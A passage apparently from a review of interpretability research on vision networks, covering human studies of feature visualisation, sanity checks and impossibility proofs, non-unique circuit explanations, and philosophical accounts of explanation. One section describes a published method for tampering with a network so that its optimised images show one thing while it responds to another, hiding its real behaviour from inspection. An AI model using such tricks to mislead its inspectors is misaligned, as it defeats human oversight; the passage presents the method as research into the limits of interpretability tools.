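To remove the shortcut altogether, Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the forced choice with two tasks that don't offer a wrong answer to eliminate. In both, participants see a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. In the "where" task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the "what" task, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

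The score for a click depends on the new photograph's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and *m* the share with a lower value than the map's average. The score is

0.5 × *p* / *m* if *p* is below *m*

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise

Suppose the average activation lies at the 70th percentile. A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75, and one at the 35th scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the click hit a spot of average activation. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.40 in this example. They would score even lower for features that are active in one small area, because the average activation for those features lies at a higher percentile.

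The team scored descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active, as measured by CLIP. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

They tested six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which learn from very large image collections without class labels and serve as a basis for many tasks. The team used sparse autoencoders to extract features, then selected those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 ImageNet photographs. The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people.

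| Model | Where (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all of them on both tasks. The models' scores for locating features and for describing them were closely related, which suggests that the two tasks measure something in common.

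People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these were the hardest to locate and people's descriptions of them agreed least. A feature can therefore seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people how clear a set of images looks, as Zhou and colleagues did with their diffusion sampler.

The size of the gap between models is less certain. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that estimates where a feature is active. When the team scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The photographs and the measure of importance also came from ImageNet classification, which may favour models trained to predict such labels. Someone who always clicked on the main object might also do well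 on many features without understanding them. Running the new task with uninformative references, as the team did for the old one, would show how much this matters.

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which models people understand. The best predictor was locality, the extent to which a feature is active in only a small part of the image. For a heatmap with *n* pixels, it is

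(√*n* − *S* / *L*) / (√*n* − 1)

where *S* is the sum of the values and *L* is the square root of the sum of their squares. A map of four pixels with values 0, 0, 0 and 1 scores (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1. A map with four equal values scores 0. Averaged over each model's features, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score and 0.99 with plausibility. Models also scored higher if they agreed with people about broad similarities between kinds of object, but agreement about fine visual detail made no significant difference.

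The importance of locality fits Fel, Wang and colleagues' finding that some features in DINOv2 are active everywhere except on the object. Such a feature is hard to locate from examples even if it plays a definite part in the model. But with many properties tested on only six models, some strong correlations could arise by chance. Six models are also too few to support the team's suggestion that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the "where" score was −0.48, which would be sizeable if it held for more models.

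### From one feature to a computation

All of these experiments test whether people can predict or describe the response of one unit or direction, not whether they understand how the network computes or uses that response. For example, a participant could score 100% on the forced-choice task for both versions of the toy corner detector, with and without the subtraction, and still not know that a plain edge activates only one of them.

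Researchers could test a circuit in a comparable way by asking people to make predictions from its connections. One group could see the car detector's circuit diagram, with windows above wheels, while another saw only the detector's optimised images and the photographs that activate it most strongly. Both groups would then predict how the detector responds to an upside-down car, or what happens when a researcher removes the unit for wheels. If the diagram adds to people's understanding, the group that saw it should predict more accurately. None of the experiments described here gave participants a circuit, so their results are not evidence for or against circuit diagrams as a way of explaining a network to people.

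Circuits researchers can also reply that these experiments apply the wrong standard. Borowski and colleagues describe the approach of *Zoom In* as natural science, in which researchers study a network closely and make claims that stand until someone refutes them. On this view, a claim about the network should be judged by whether it is true. An account of the curve detectors could be correct even if a crowd worker can't apply it after ten minutes of practice, just as a correct account of a cell may take years of training to follow. The account of the curve circuit also rests on months of measurement and on weights that the team could inspect, while the participants had a few images and couldn't run further tests.

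The reply is a stronger defence of a circuit's connections than of its labels. Circuits researchers name most units by looking at optimised images and dataset examples, which is close to what the participants did. The 2020 experiments found no significant advantage for people who already knew about convolutional networks, so expertise alone may not stop a researcher from misreading the pictures. The participants' mistakes are therefore a direct reason to be cautious about labels based mainly on pictures, such as those in the dog-head circuit.

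## Sanity checks and proofs about what each method can show

The participants in these experiments may have misread the pictures, or the pictures may have little to do with how the network processes photographs, in which case even a perfect reader would learn little from them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes* by examining the network itself, without human participants. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's strongest and weakest stimuli. Other researchers have since examined circuit explanations just as critically.

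### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats share paws, whiskers and fur, so they should activate many of the same units in a network. A good optimised image for the class "cat" should activate many of those units too. If it reaches a high cat score through mostly different units, it doesn't show what makes the network recognise cats in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten optimised images for each class score in InceptionV1. They ran these images through the network, along with photographs it classified correctly. For each pair of images, they ranked each image's activations in a layer by size and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Each ranking includes every unit at every position, or 802,816 activations in the largest layer. They used a sample because they estimated that a full comparison would take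 about 1,800 years.

Even unrelated photographs activate some of the same units, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. The team therefore rescaled it:

score = (*v* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*)

Here *v* is the average correlation between a class's optimised images and its photographs, *s* is the average between photographs of the same class, and *d* is the average between photographs of different classes. If *s* is 0.30, *d* is 0.20 and *v* is 0.22, the score is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2.

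The score stays near 0 in the first two thirds of InceptionV1, so in these layers an optimised image of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat about as little as a photograph of a teapot does. The score rises in the last few layers, as expected, because the images were optimised to produce a high class score at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They suggest this may be why people predict activations better from photographs than from optimised images.

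Optimised images look unlike anything in the training data, and a reviewer asked whether this alone could explain the low scores. The team recalculated *s* and *d* with two other sets of photographs, ImageNet-V2 (new pictures of the same classes) and NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes). In all but the last few layers, same-class photographs in both sets were still much more alike than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs. The team concluded that unfamiliarity either plays no role or is far greater for optimised images than for NINCO photographs.

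This control is weaker than it looks, because it compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, while the test compares optimised images with photographs, a different kind of image. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats. If drawings also scored near 0 in the early layers, the low scores would be little evidence of anything specific to optimised images.

The scale also magnifies small differences. Two cats in different poses have few edges in the same places, so in an early layer *s* may be only slightly higher than *d*. The team left out layers where the two differed by less than 0.01, but if *s* is 0.22 and *d* is 0.20, a change of only 0.02 in *v* still moves the score from 0 to 1. The result is consistent over many layers, so it is unlikely to be noise, but the difference behind it could be small in some of them.

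A more basic problem is that photographs of a class share backgrounds as well as objects. Photographs of fish often show water, which raises *s*. An optimised image that correctly leaves out the water would then score lower, although advocates of optimised images recommend leaving out such background. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an image passes the check but misleads the viewer. For example, a unit may respond to grass while its optimised image shows a realistic cow on grass. They therefore regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable picture, though the water example suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either.

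The check is still good evidence that these pictures are not substitutes for photographs, but it covers only class scores in one network. Circuits researchers mostly use pictures of inner units, and pictures of a curve detector in mixed3b pass through far fewer layers. VITAL, the matching method of Görgün and colleagues, would probably do better on the check, though it ignores the positions of activations, which the check compares.

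### Units that no photograph activates

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images misleading while barely changing its outputs on photographs. The images can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the network. Ordinary ResNets contain silent units, which stay at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set, yet activation maximisation still produces ordinary-looking images for them. An earlier version of the paper shows five of these images alongside five from active units and identifies which are which in a footnote.

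This can happen in a variant of the toy corner detector that computes max(0, V + H − 5.5) instead of max(0, V + H − 4). A corner between pure black and pure white gives 3 + 3 − 5.5 = 0.5. At 90% of that contrast, V and H are each 2.7, so the sum is −0.1 and the ReLU outputs zero. If no training photograph contains a corner with more contrast than that, none of them activates the unit, but its optimised image is still the same black-and-white corner as before.

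The picture correctly shows that a perfect corner excites this unit. But calling the unit a corner detector would misdescribe its role, because it sends nothing to later layers on any training photograph. Recording its activations over the dataset would reveal the mistake.

### What a maximum and a minimum leave open

The proofs in *Don't trust your eyes* assume that activation maximisation never fails. They model a unit as a function *f* that takes an image, written as numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations, and may use any rule to predict the unit's activation for a new image.

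One simple rule is to ignore the two images and always guess halfway between the two activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same two extreme images and activations for which the rule's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

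The idea behind the proof is easiest to follow with a single-pixel image. One unit's activation rises slowly from 0 on black to 0.01 on mid-grey, then steeply to 1 on white. Another unit's rises steeply from 0 on black to 0.99 on mid-grey, then slowly to 1 on white. Both units have white as their optimised image and black as their weakest stimulus, so any prediction of the mid-grey activation from these two images is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of the units. The proof replaces the slow rises with flat sections, which raises this minimum error to half the activation range. A ReLU network can compute these functions exactly because they are piecewise linear.

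Knowing something about the unit in advance helps surprisingly little. In the table, "yes" means that the viewer can always predict correctly, and "no" means that no rule can guarantee a correct prediction.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict the activation, exactly or closely | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
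| The network was trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| Its output changes no faster than a known rate (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of flat or straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase (monotonic) | No | No |
| It curves upwards like a bowl (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No |
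| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the guaranteed minimum error falls from half the range to a quarter. A unit with one input and a straight-line response is fully predictable because two points determine a line.

The entry for weighted sums with several inputs is perhaps the most surprising, since these are the simplest units a network can have. Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*. One unit computes 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* and another computes 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*. Both give 0 when the pixels are black and 1 when they are white, so they share both extremes:

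| Image (*a*, *b*) | 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* | 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The optimised images are identical, but the units respond in nearly opposite ways to (1, 0), a picture in which only the first pixel is white. We can tell the units apart by reading their weights or by measuring their responses to this picture. Researchers use drawn test images in the same way to tell real units apart.

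The example also shows a small error in the proof for affine functions, which treats any function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable. These two functions both have their minimum there but can't be distinguished. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't cover this case.

A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose the program may only choose images where *a*² + *b*² is at most 1, which limits the total brightness. The best image is then about (0.99, 0.11) for the first unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the second, each in the same proportions as the unit's weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding such a penalty could make affine functions predictable. Real activation maximisation almost always uses a penalty or another prior, so researchers usually don't look at the plain maximum in the theorem. But nobody has shown that the usual penalties have this benefit for a deep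 network.

### How far the proof applies to trained networks

This worst-case proof shows that a misleading partner exists for almost every unit, but not that training on photographs would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their examples are very simple functions that networks could easily learn in training, but they accept that nobody knows how often this happens. Finding out would require a theory of which networks training tends to produce, which they leave as an open problem.

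The worst case is also compatible with people predicting activations better than chance, because a viewer's way of reading the pictures may work for the units in InceptionV1 and fail for others with the same extremes. Geirhos and colleagues add that viewers currently cannot tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The experiments with people partly fill this gap by measuring how often the reading succeeds. Accuracy fell nearly to chance when the new photographs were less extreme, as the theorem would lead one to expect, since extremes give the least information about what lies between them.

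If the proof describes a real difficulty, people should find simpler units easier to understand from optimised images. The team tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using existing data from human participants. They started activation maximisation from photographs that already excited a unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. For a purely linear unit, the direction wouldn't change. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps were somewhat easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between directional change and interpretability. Over all 512 steps, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer significant. A different measure of linearity gave a correlation of 0.02. The team calls this very preliminary evidence, and since only the first correlation was significant, it is best treated as a hypothesis for another experiment.

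Geirhos and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict a unit's response to new images, and they acknowledge that this definition won't satisfy everyone. They endorse continuing to use optimised images to explore a network, in combination with other evidence. Few circuits researchers would disagree with this advice. Cammarata and colleagues had already combined evidence in this way for unit 379, and each of their further tests rules out many units that share the same strongest stimulus. The theorem is a much more serious problem for the labels that researchers have given to thousands of units from an optimised image and a few top photographs.

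### Many circuits for one behaviour

The weights settled the case of the two weighted sums because nothing was left out. A circuit explanation of a real network leaves out most of the weights and adds an interpretation of the rest. Two researchers could therefore reach different explanations of the same network that both pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

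Their main example is exclusive or (one input or the other, but not both), the function to which Olah and colleagues compared the dog-head circuit. With inputs *a* and *b*, a network could compute it as

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

or as

(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*).

The formulas always give the same result, but they require different intermediate units. The first requires one for "*a* without *b*", much like the pathway for left-facing heads, and the second requires one for "both".

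Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute this function. They then ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 parts, or circuits, that reproduced the function perfectly. They looked for interpretations of each circuit by matching its units to logic gates such as "and" and "or". On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted a circuit's activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

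One circuit can have several interpretations because activations can take many values, while logic gates output only 0 or 1. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If a researcher counts any output above 0.2 as 1, the unit computes "or", but with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes "and". Both interpretations are acceptable as long as the researcher can also find gates that fit the later units.

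The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a proposed algorithm and searching the network for it. To test a match, they used a method similar to activation patching. They replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from another input, then made the same swap at the corresponding place in the network. A match is perfect if the algorithm and the network give the same output after every such swap. Two different algorithms for computing exclusive or passed this test, and the search found 159 perfect matches between them and parts of the network. So even a demanding causal test did not establish which algorithm the network uses.

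Larger networks allowed more explanations. Among networks where the search found any interpreted circuits, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for image classifiers, which must separate a thousand classes with shared units, but the experiment is far too small to predict what happens in them.

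These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. If a network has ten connections that make no difference to the answer, a circuit can include or leave out each of them, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits with the same essential parts. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, even when those parts overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper on language models, avoids this problem with a stricter definition, which calls non-uniqueness strong only if two circuits both preserve accuracy within a set tolerance and share few of their connections.

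The exclusive-or (XOR) function also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. An explanation of a curve detector must fit its responses to curves of many sizes and orientations, as well as the position and sign of its weights. The experiments on logic gates don't show how many competing explanations would meet all these requirements.

In one experiment that did involve images, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers, which had only three units each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' outputs. Each gives a circuit for the entire task when joined to the untouched earlier layers. This shows that the problem can occur in a network that processes images, although the layers they searched were about as small as before, and distinguishing zeros from ones is very easy.

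Evidence about larger models comes mainly from language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews research in which several interchangeable pathways in Llama-2 7B produced the answer simultaneously. It also cites a theoretical result that, for data with a hierarchical structure, training spreads the ability to predict over several components, so that others can compensate when a researcher removes one. In such cases the network computes the answer in more than one way, so finding two circuits is not an error, and reporting only one of them as the explanation is incomplete. This differs from the unit that can be read as either "and" or "or", where a single computation has two descriptions.

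Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search with other photographs and found that the choice of data adds to the uncertainty. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report that small changes to the inputs or settings can produce vastly different circuits. Anani and colleagues designed their certification to reduce this instability.

Whether several valid explanations are a problem depends on what they are for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any of them. The present criteria are too weak for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account because it has one extra unit. The paper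 suggests requiring a justification for leaving out the rest of the network, and testing each explanation by several independent criteria. The seven arguments in *Zoom In* follow the suggestion to use several criteria, but most of the connections in its diagrams would fail the justification requirement because nobody has measured what the omitted weights do.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

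A circuit can also match the network on the data researchers used to find the circuit but behave differently on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained a two-layer transformer to match brackets, as in "([])", on sequences with up to 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The model learned to calculate each bracket's nesting depth and used it to find the opening bracket that still needed closing.

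Researchers often interpret such a model by compressing its internal lists of numbers to the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this to the lists that determine which parts of the input a second-layer attention head draws on, then ran the compressed model. With only four directions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated what the original could do.

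This is probably because compression preserves strong features and discards weak ones. The strongest directions recorded roughly whether a depth was odd or even, which is enough to tell depth 3 from depth 4 but not from depth 5. If most familiar sequences only require telling odd depths from even ones, they won't reveal that the other distinctions have been lost. A sparse autoencoder that leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained could fail for the same reason.

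Another simplification, which forced the attention head to attend only to the position with the highest weight, had the opposite effect. This version matched the original on familiar and new patterns but did slightly better on more deeply nested brackets. A simplified model can therefore also make the original look more capable than it is, and matching the original on one kind of new data doesn't guarantee matching it on another.

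The team found similar gaps in a four-layer model they trained to predict the next character in Java code. Compressed attention heads agreed less with the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. Its agreement on repeated words fell to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But there was no such gap for deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar data doesn't always cause a failure. The experiments simplified only one attention head at a time, and Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

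None of these models processed images, but vision research has related findings. Friedman and colleagues cite 2019 work by Hooker and colleagues, in which pruning image classifiers mainly harmed performance on particular images, often ones that people also find hard to classify. They also note that neuroscientists long studied retinal cells with bars and grids, which could not have revealed that some of these cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background. The match between the handwritten curve detectors and the originals is similarly limited to simple drawings.

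For a circuit in a vision network, the comparable test is whether it gives the same answers as the full network on unfamiliar images, including the same wrong answers. A circuit can be accurate and still fail this test. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 87% of the photographs. The circuits therefore can't be used to predict how the network will classify those photographs.

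## What should count as an explanation

The certified circuits recognise photographs in ImageNet-A that the full network gets wrong. This result may satisfy a researcher who wants to know which units are enough to recognise a crocodile, but one who wants to know why the full network mistakes the crocodile for something else learns very little from it. These researchers can therefore disagree about whether the circuit explains anything, even if they agree on every measurement.

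Olah and colleagues thought such disagreements were typical of a young field. In *Zoom In*, they compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as science without a paradigm, in which researchers don't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark that would score every method and others wanted user studies, but Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science.

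### Four standards for one curve detector

The research described so far uses at least four standards for explanations, and the explanation of unit 379, the curve detector in layer mixed3b, meets each to a different degree.

The oldest standard for an explanation is a recognisable picture of what excites the unit. The tests of MACO and VITAL applied this standard by measuring how well classifiers recognised the images. Unit 379 meets it easily because its optimised images show curves. But the images don't explain why short perpendicular lines appear beside the curves, what causes the unit's many weak activations, or how the network computes any of this.

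An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems objects to treating such pictures as evidence at all. Researchers adjust the penalties and transformations until the images look meaningful to them, so the images' appearance can't confirm that the units are meaningful. The essay compares this to a psychologist trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. This is a good objection to the general claim that networks consist of understandable units. It is weaker against a claim about one unit, because the 2017 recipe was the same for every unit in InceptionV1 and wasn't tuned to make unit 379 in particular produce curves.

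A stricter standard is that an explanation should let a person predict the unit's response to a new image. The forced-choice experiments measure this, and Geirhos and colleagues built their proofs on it. Someone who knows that unit 379 detects curves at one orientation can predict fairly well how it will respond to a rotated photograph, but will do worse with drawn curves, to which the unit responds less smoothly. Prediction alone is not enough, because a copy of InceptionV1 predicts every response of unit 379 perfectly without explaining any of them. The standard makes sense only if the prediction comes from a description that a person can use.

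Olah and colleagues want an algorithm that people can read from the weights and use to predict what happens when someone edits them. In the curve circuit, for example, if inhibition between opposite orientations removes the weak response to reversed curves, setting the inhibitory weights to zero should bring that response back. If it doesn't, the explanation of the inhibition is wrong or incomplete.

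Olah and colleagues add that if a circuit is small enough, a claim about its behaviour becomes a mathematical question. In the toy corner detector, max(0, V + H − 4), for example, V can't exceed 3. If H is 0, the sum is at most −1, so no image without a horizontal edge can activate the unit. No set of test images could establish this as firmly. The curve circuit is too large for a proof by hand, and its diagram leaves out the small weights.

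Researchers who look for faithful circuits ask whether part of a network is enough to preserve a behaviour. For unit 379, they could keep the inputs from line and curve detectors, replace the other inputs with values from an image without curves, and measure how much of the unit's response to curves remains. That would show how much the small weights matter. But the result wouldn't depend on anyone knowing what the line detectors detect, so it can't replace an interpretation of the parts.

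### The argument from outputs

All four standards can leave out what the network uses a unit for. For example, in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to judge the curvature of a surface from its shading and found units that looked like edge detectors but had a different function.

*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes the network. Its 122 input units modelled cells in the retina, which compare the brightness at one point with the brightness around it. Its 24 output units represented how strongly the surface curved, in which direction, and whether it was convex or concave. Training determined the function of the 27 hidden units between them. The network learned from 2,000 images of smooth, matte surfaces lit from different directions. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average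 correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

Most of the hidden units had bands of positive and negative incoming weights, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists commonly regarded as edge or bar detectors. But the network can't have learned these units to find edges, because Sejnowski and Lehky had excluded sharp boundaries from the training images. The outgoing weights indicated the units' function better. Some units mainly helped determine the direction of greatest curvature, and others mainly helped distinguish convex from concave. A few units with circular receptive fields seemed to help compare the largest and smallest curvatures. The same three types appeared whenever the researchers retrained the network from different random weights.

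The output units are an even clearer example. When Sejnowski and Lehky tested them with bars of light, as a physiologist would, the units preferred bars of a particular orientation and responded less to bars that were too long. Some cells in the visual cortex do the same. Someone with only these measurements would probably call the units bar detectors, although the researchers had trained them to report curvature.

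Sejnowski and Lehky call the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field. Two units can have the same receptive field but different projective fields. Suppose a network contains two copies of the toy corner detector, with identical incoming weights and optimised images. One excites a square detector, which helps the network to find squares. The other inhibits a circle detector, because a corner is evidence against a circle, and this stops the network from mistaking squares for circles.

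This is a strong argument against inferring a unit's function from an optimised image. Activation maximisation on one of the banded hidden units would produce light and dark bands, because the input that most excites a weighted sum resembles its weights. This image would correctly show what excites the unit but would mislead readers about how the network uses it. Dataset examples would be less misleading, since they would show the shaded surfaces the network was trained on. They still wouldn't show whether later units use the response to find the direction of a curve or to tell a bump from a hollow.

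The argument only partly supports the circuits programme. A hidden unit looked like an edge detector because of its incoming weights, so a circuits researcher who studied only how the network builds the unit would have made the same mistake. Of the three arguments from connections in *Zoom In*, only the one about how the network uses a feature depends on the projective field, which is the unit's outgoing connections.

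Sejnowski and Lehky also had an advantage that circuits researchers usually lack, because they chose what each output unit should represent. In InceptionV1, only the class scores have assigned meanings, and seven blocks lie between them and the curve detectors. The next units that use the curve detectors have names such as "circle" and "spiral", which researchers chose largely by looking at pictures. Interpreting a projective field in the middle of a network therefore depends on the methods criticised in the argument.

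Ablation gives more direct evidence. Removing the bed unit harmed the recognition of bedrooms, and nobody had to infer from pictures what that class means. But the size of the loss doesn't show the steps between the unit and the network's answer. Sejnowski and Lehky add that several units may together carry information that isn't apparent from any one of them, which is a difficulty for both programmes.

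### Mechanisms as parts and activities

Philosophers of science have worked on similar problems, mostly with biology in mind. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", from a starting condition to a final one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most commonly cited characterisations. It adds that philosophers in this tradition generally don't try to give necessary and sufficient conditions, so the definition may not settle every borderline case.

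One example from Machamer and colleagues is the signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The arrangement matters too, because the molecules wouldn't reach the receptors if the cells were too far apart. Machamer and colleagues hold that describing such a mechanism explains the phenomenon. If the description has the form A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is.

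The curve circuit fits this account well. Its entities are the line and curve detectors, its activities are excitation and inhibition, and its organisation includes the positions of the weights in each grid and the order of the layers. Its gaps are also easy to identify. For example, the multiplied-out weights skip the ReLU. The links in the replacement model for vision transformers leave larger gaps, and the edges in a faithful circuit from Vi-CD usually don't specify what one part sends to another.

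An optimised image describes much less of a mechanism. It shows a property of one entity, what excites a unit, and leaves out all the stages between the pixels and that unit. Machamer and colleagues consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe mechanisms only in terms of such things as properties, inputs and outputs. But a mechanism includes entities as well as activities, and researchers need to know what the units respond to before they can describe what the units do to one another. On this account, feature visualisation contributes to a mechanistic explanation but is not itself one.

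The account also clarifies the argument from outputs. Machamer and colleagues define a function as the role something plays in a mechanism, so the heart's function is to deliver oxygen by pumping blood through the rest of the circulatory system. The label "curve detector" mainly describes what a unit responds to. By this definition, the unit's functions are its contributions to detecting circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and it can have as many functions as there are mechanisms that use it.

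Machamer and colleagues limited their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether it applied elsewhere. In 2024, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook applied ideas from this tradition to AI in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that much research on explaining AI divides a system into separate problems without showing how the trained system works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together. Their argument supports the aims of the circuits programme more than its present results, most of which concern one unit, one family or one class.

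### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

James Woodward's 2003 philosophy book *Making Things Happen* sets a different requirement. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Woodward holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and that a causal explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a trial can show that a drug makes patients recover by comparing those who took it with those who took a placebo. This explains the recovery even if nobody knows how the drug works.

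If an explanation is something that helps answer what-if questions, ablating the bed unit explains something about the network, even without an account of the stages in between, because it shows that the network would have recognised fewer bedrooms if the unit had been silent. Activation maximisation also helps answer such questions, since it repeatedly changes the pixels and records how the activation changes. The curve circuit can be used to answer more of them, because it covers changes to the weights and intermediate units as well as to the image.

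The quality of an answer depends on the intervention. Hitchcock and Woodward require that an intervention "not exert any causal influence" on the outcome except through the variable under study. Rounding the corner of a drawn angle comes close to meeting this condition, because almost nothing else changes. The squares that Zimmermann and colleagues used to hide parts of photographs meet it less well. The border of a square adds four edges to the image, so a unit that responds to edges may change its activation because of them rather than because of what the square hides. Replacing noise with an optimised image changes thousands of pixels, some only because of the penalty.

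Woodward doesn't require a causal relation to hold everywhere. It has to be invariant, which means that it continues to hold under some range of changes, and a wider range makes for a better explanation. Geirhos and colleagues built a network that shows why the range matters. They combined a unit D that responds to doughnuts, a unit F that responds to feathers, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during activation maximisation. In simplified form, the new unit A computes

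B = max(0, D − *k* × E)

C = max(0, F − *k* × (1 − E))

A = B + C

where *k* is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of feathers with D = 1, F = 8 and E = 1, B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8. For a synthetic image with D = 20, F = 1 and E = 0, B is 20 and C is 0, so A is 20. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues used this design to change the pictures of every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

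The doughnut picture is a correct answer to one what-if question, because showing it to the network activates A, but the relation doesn't hold for photographs. Reading the weights would reveal the two branches and the switch between them, which is a clear advantage of the circuits approach. But anyone reading the weights would also have to work out what E detects, and E is a trained classifier whose weights may be hard to interpret.

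The review points out a philosophical weakness in Woodward's theory: it defines causes through interventions, but an intervention is itself a causal notion. This matters less for neural networks than for most subjects because researchers can carry out the interventions. They can set a unit to any value, hold all the others fixed and repeat the experiment exactly, which biologists cannot do with a living brain.

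*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, 2025) combines the two accounts and proposes four conditions for explanations in this field. They should be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe causal steps from input to output, and be falsifiable. An optimised image can meet some of these conditions but lacks the causal steps. The curve circuit comes close to meeting all four. A circuit made of learned features meets the second condition only if its features' directions exist in the network, which is doubtful for directions that disappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

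### What "mechanistic" means

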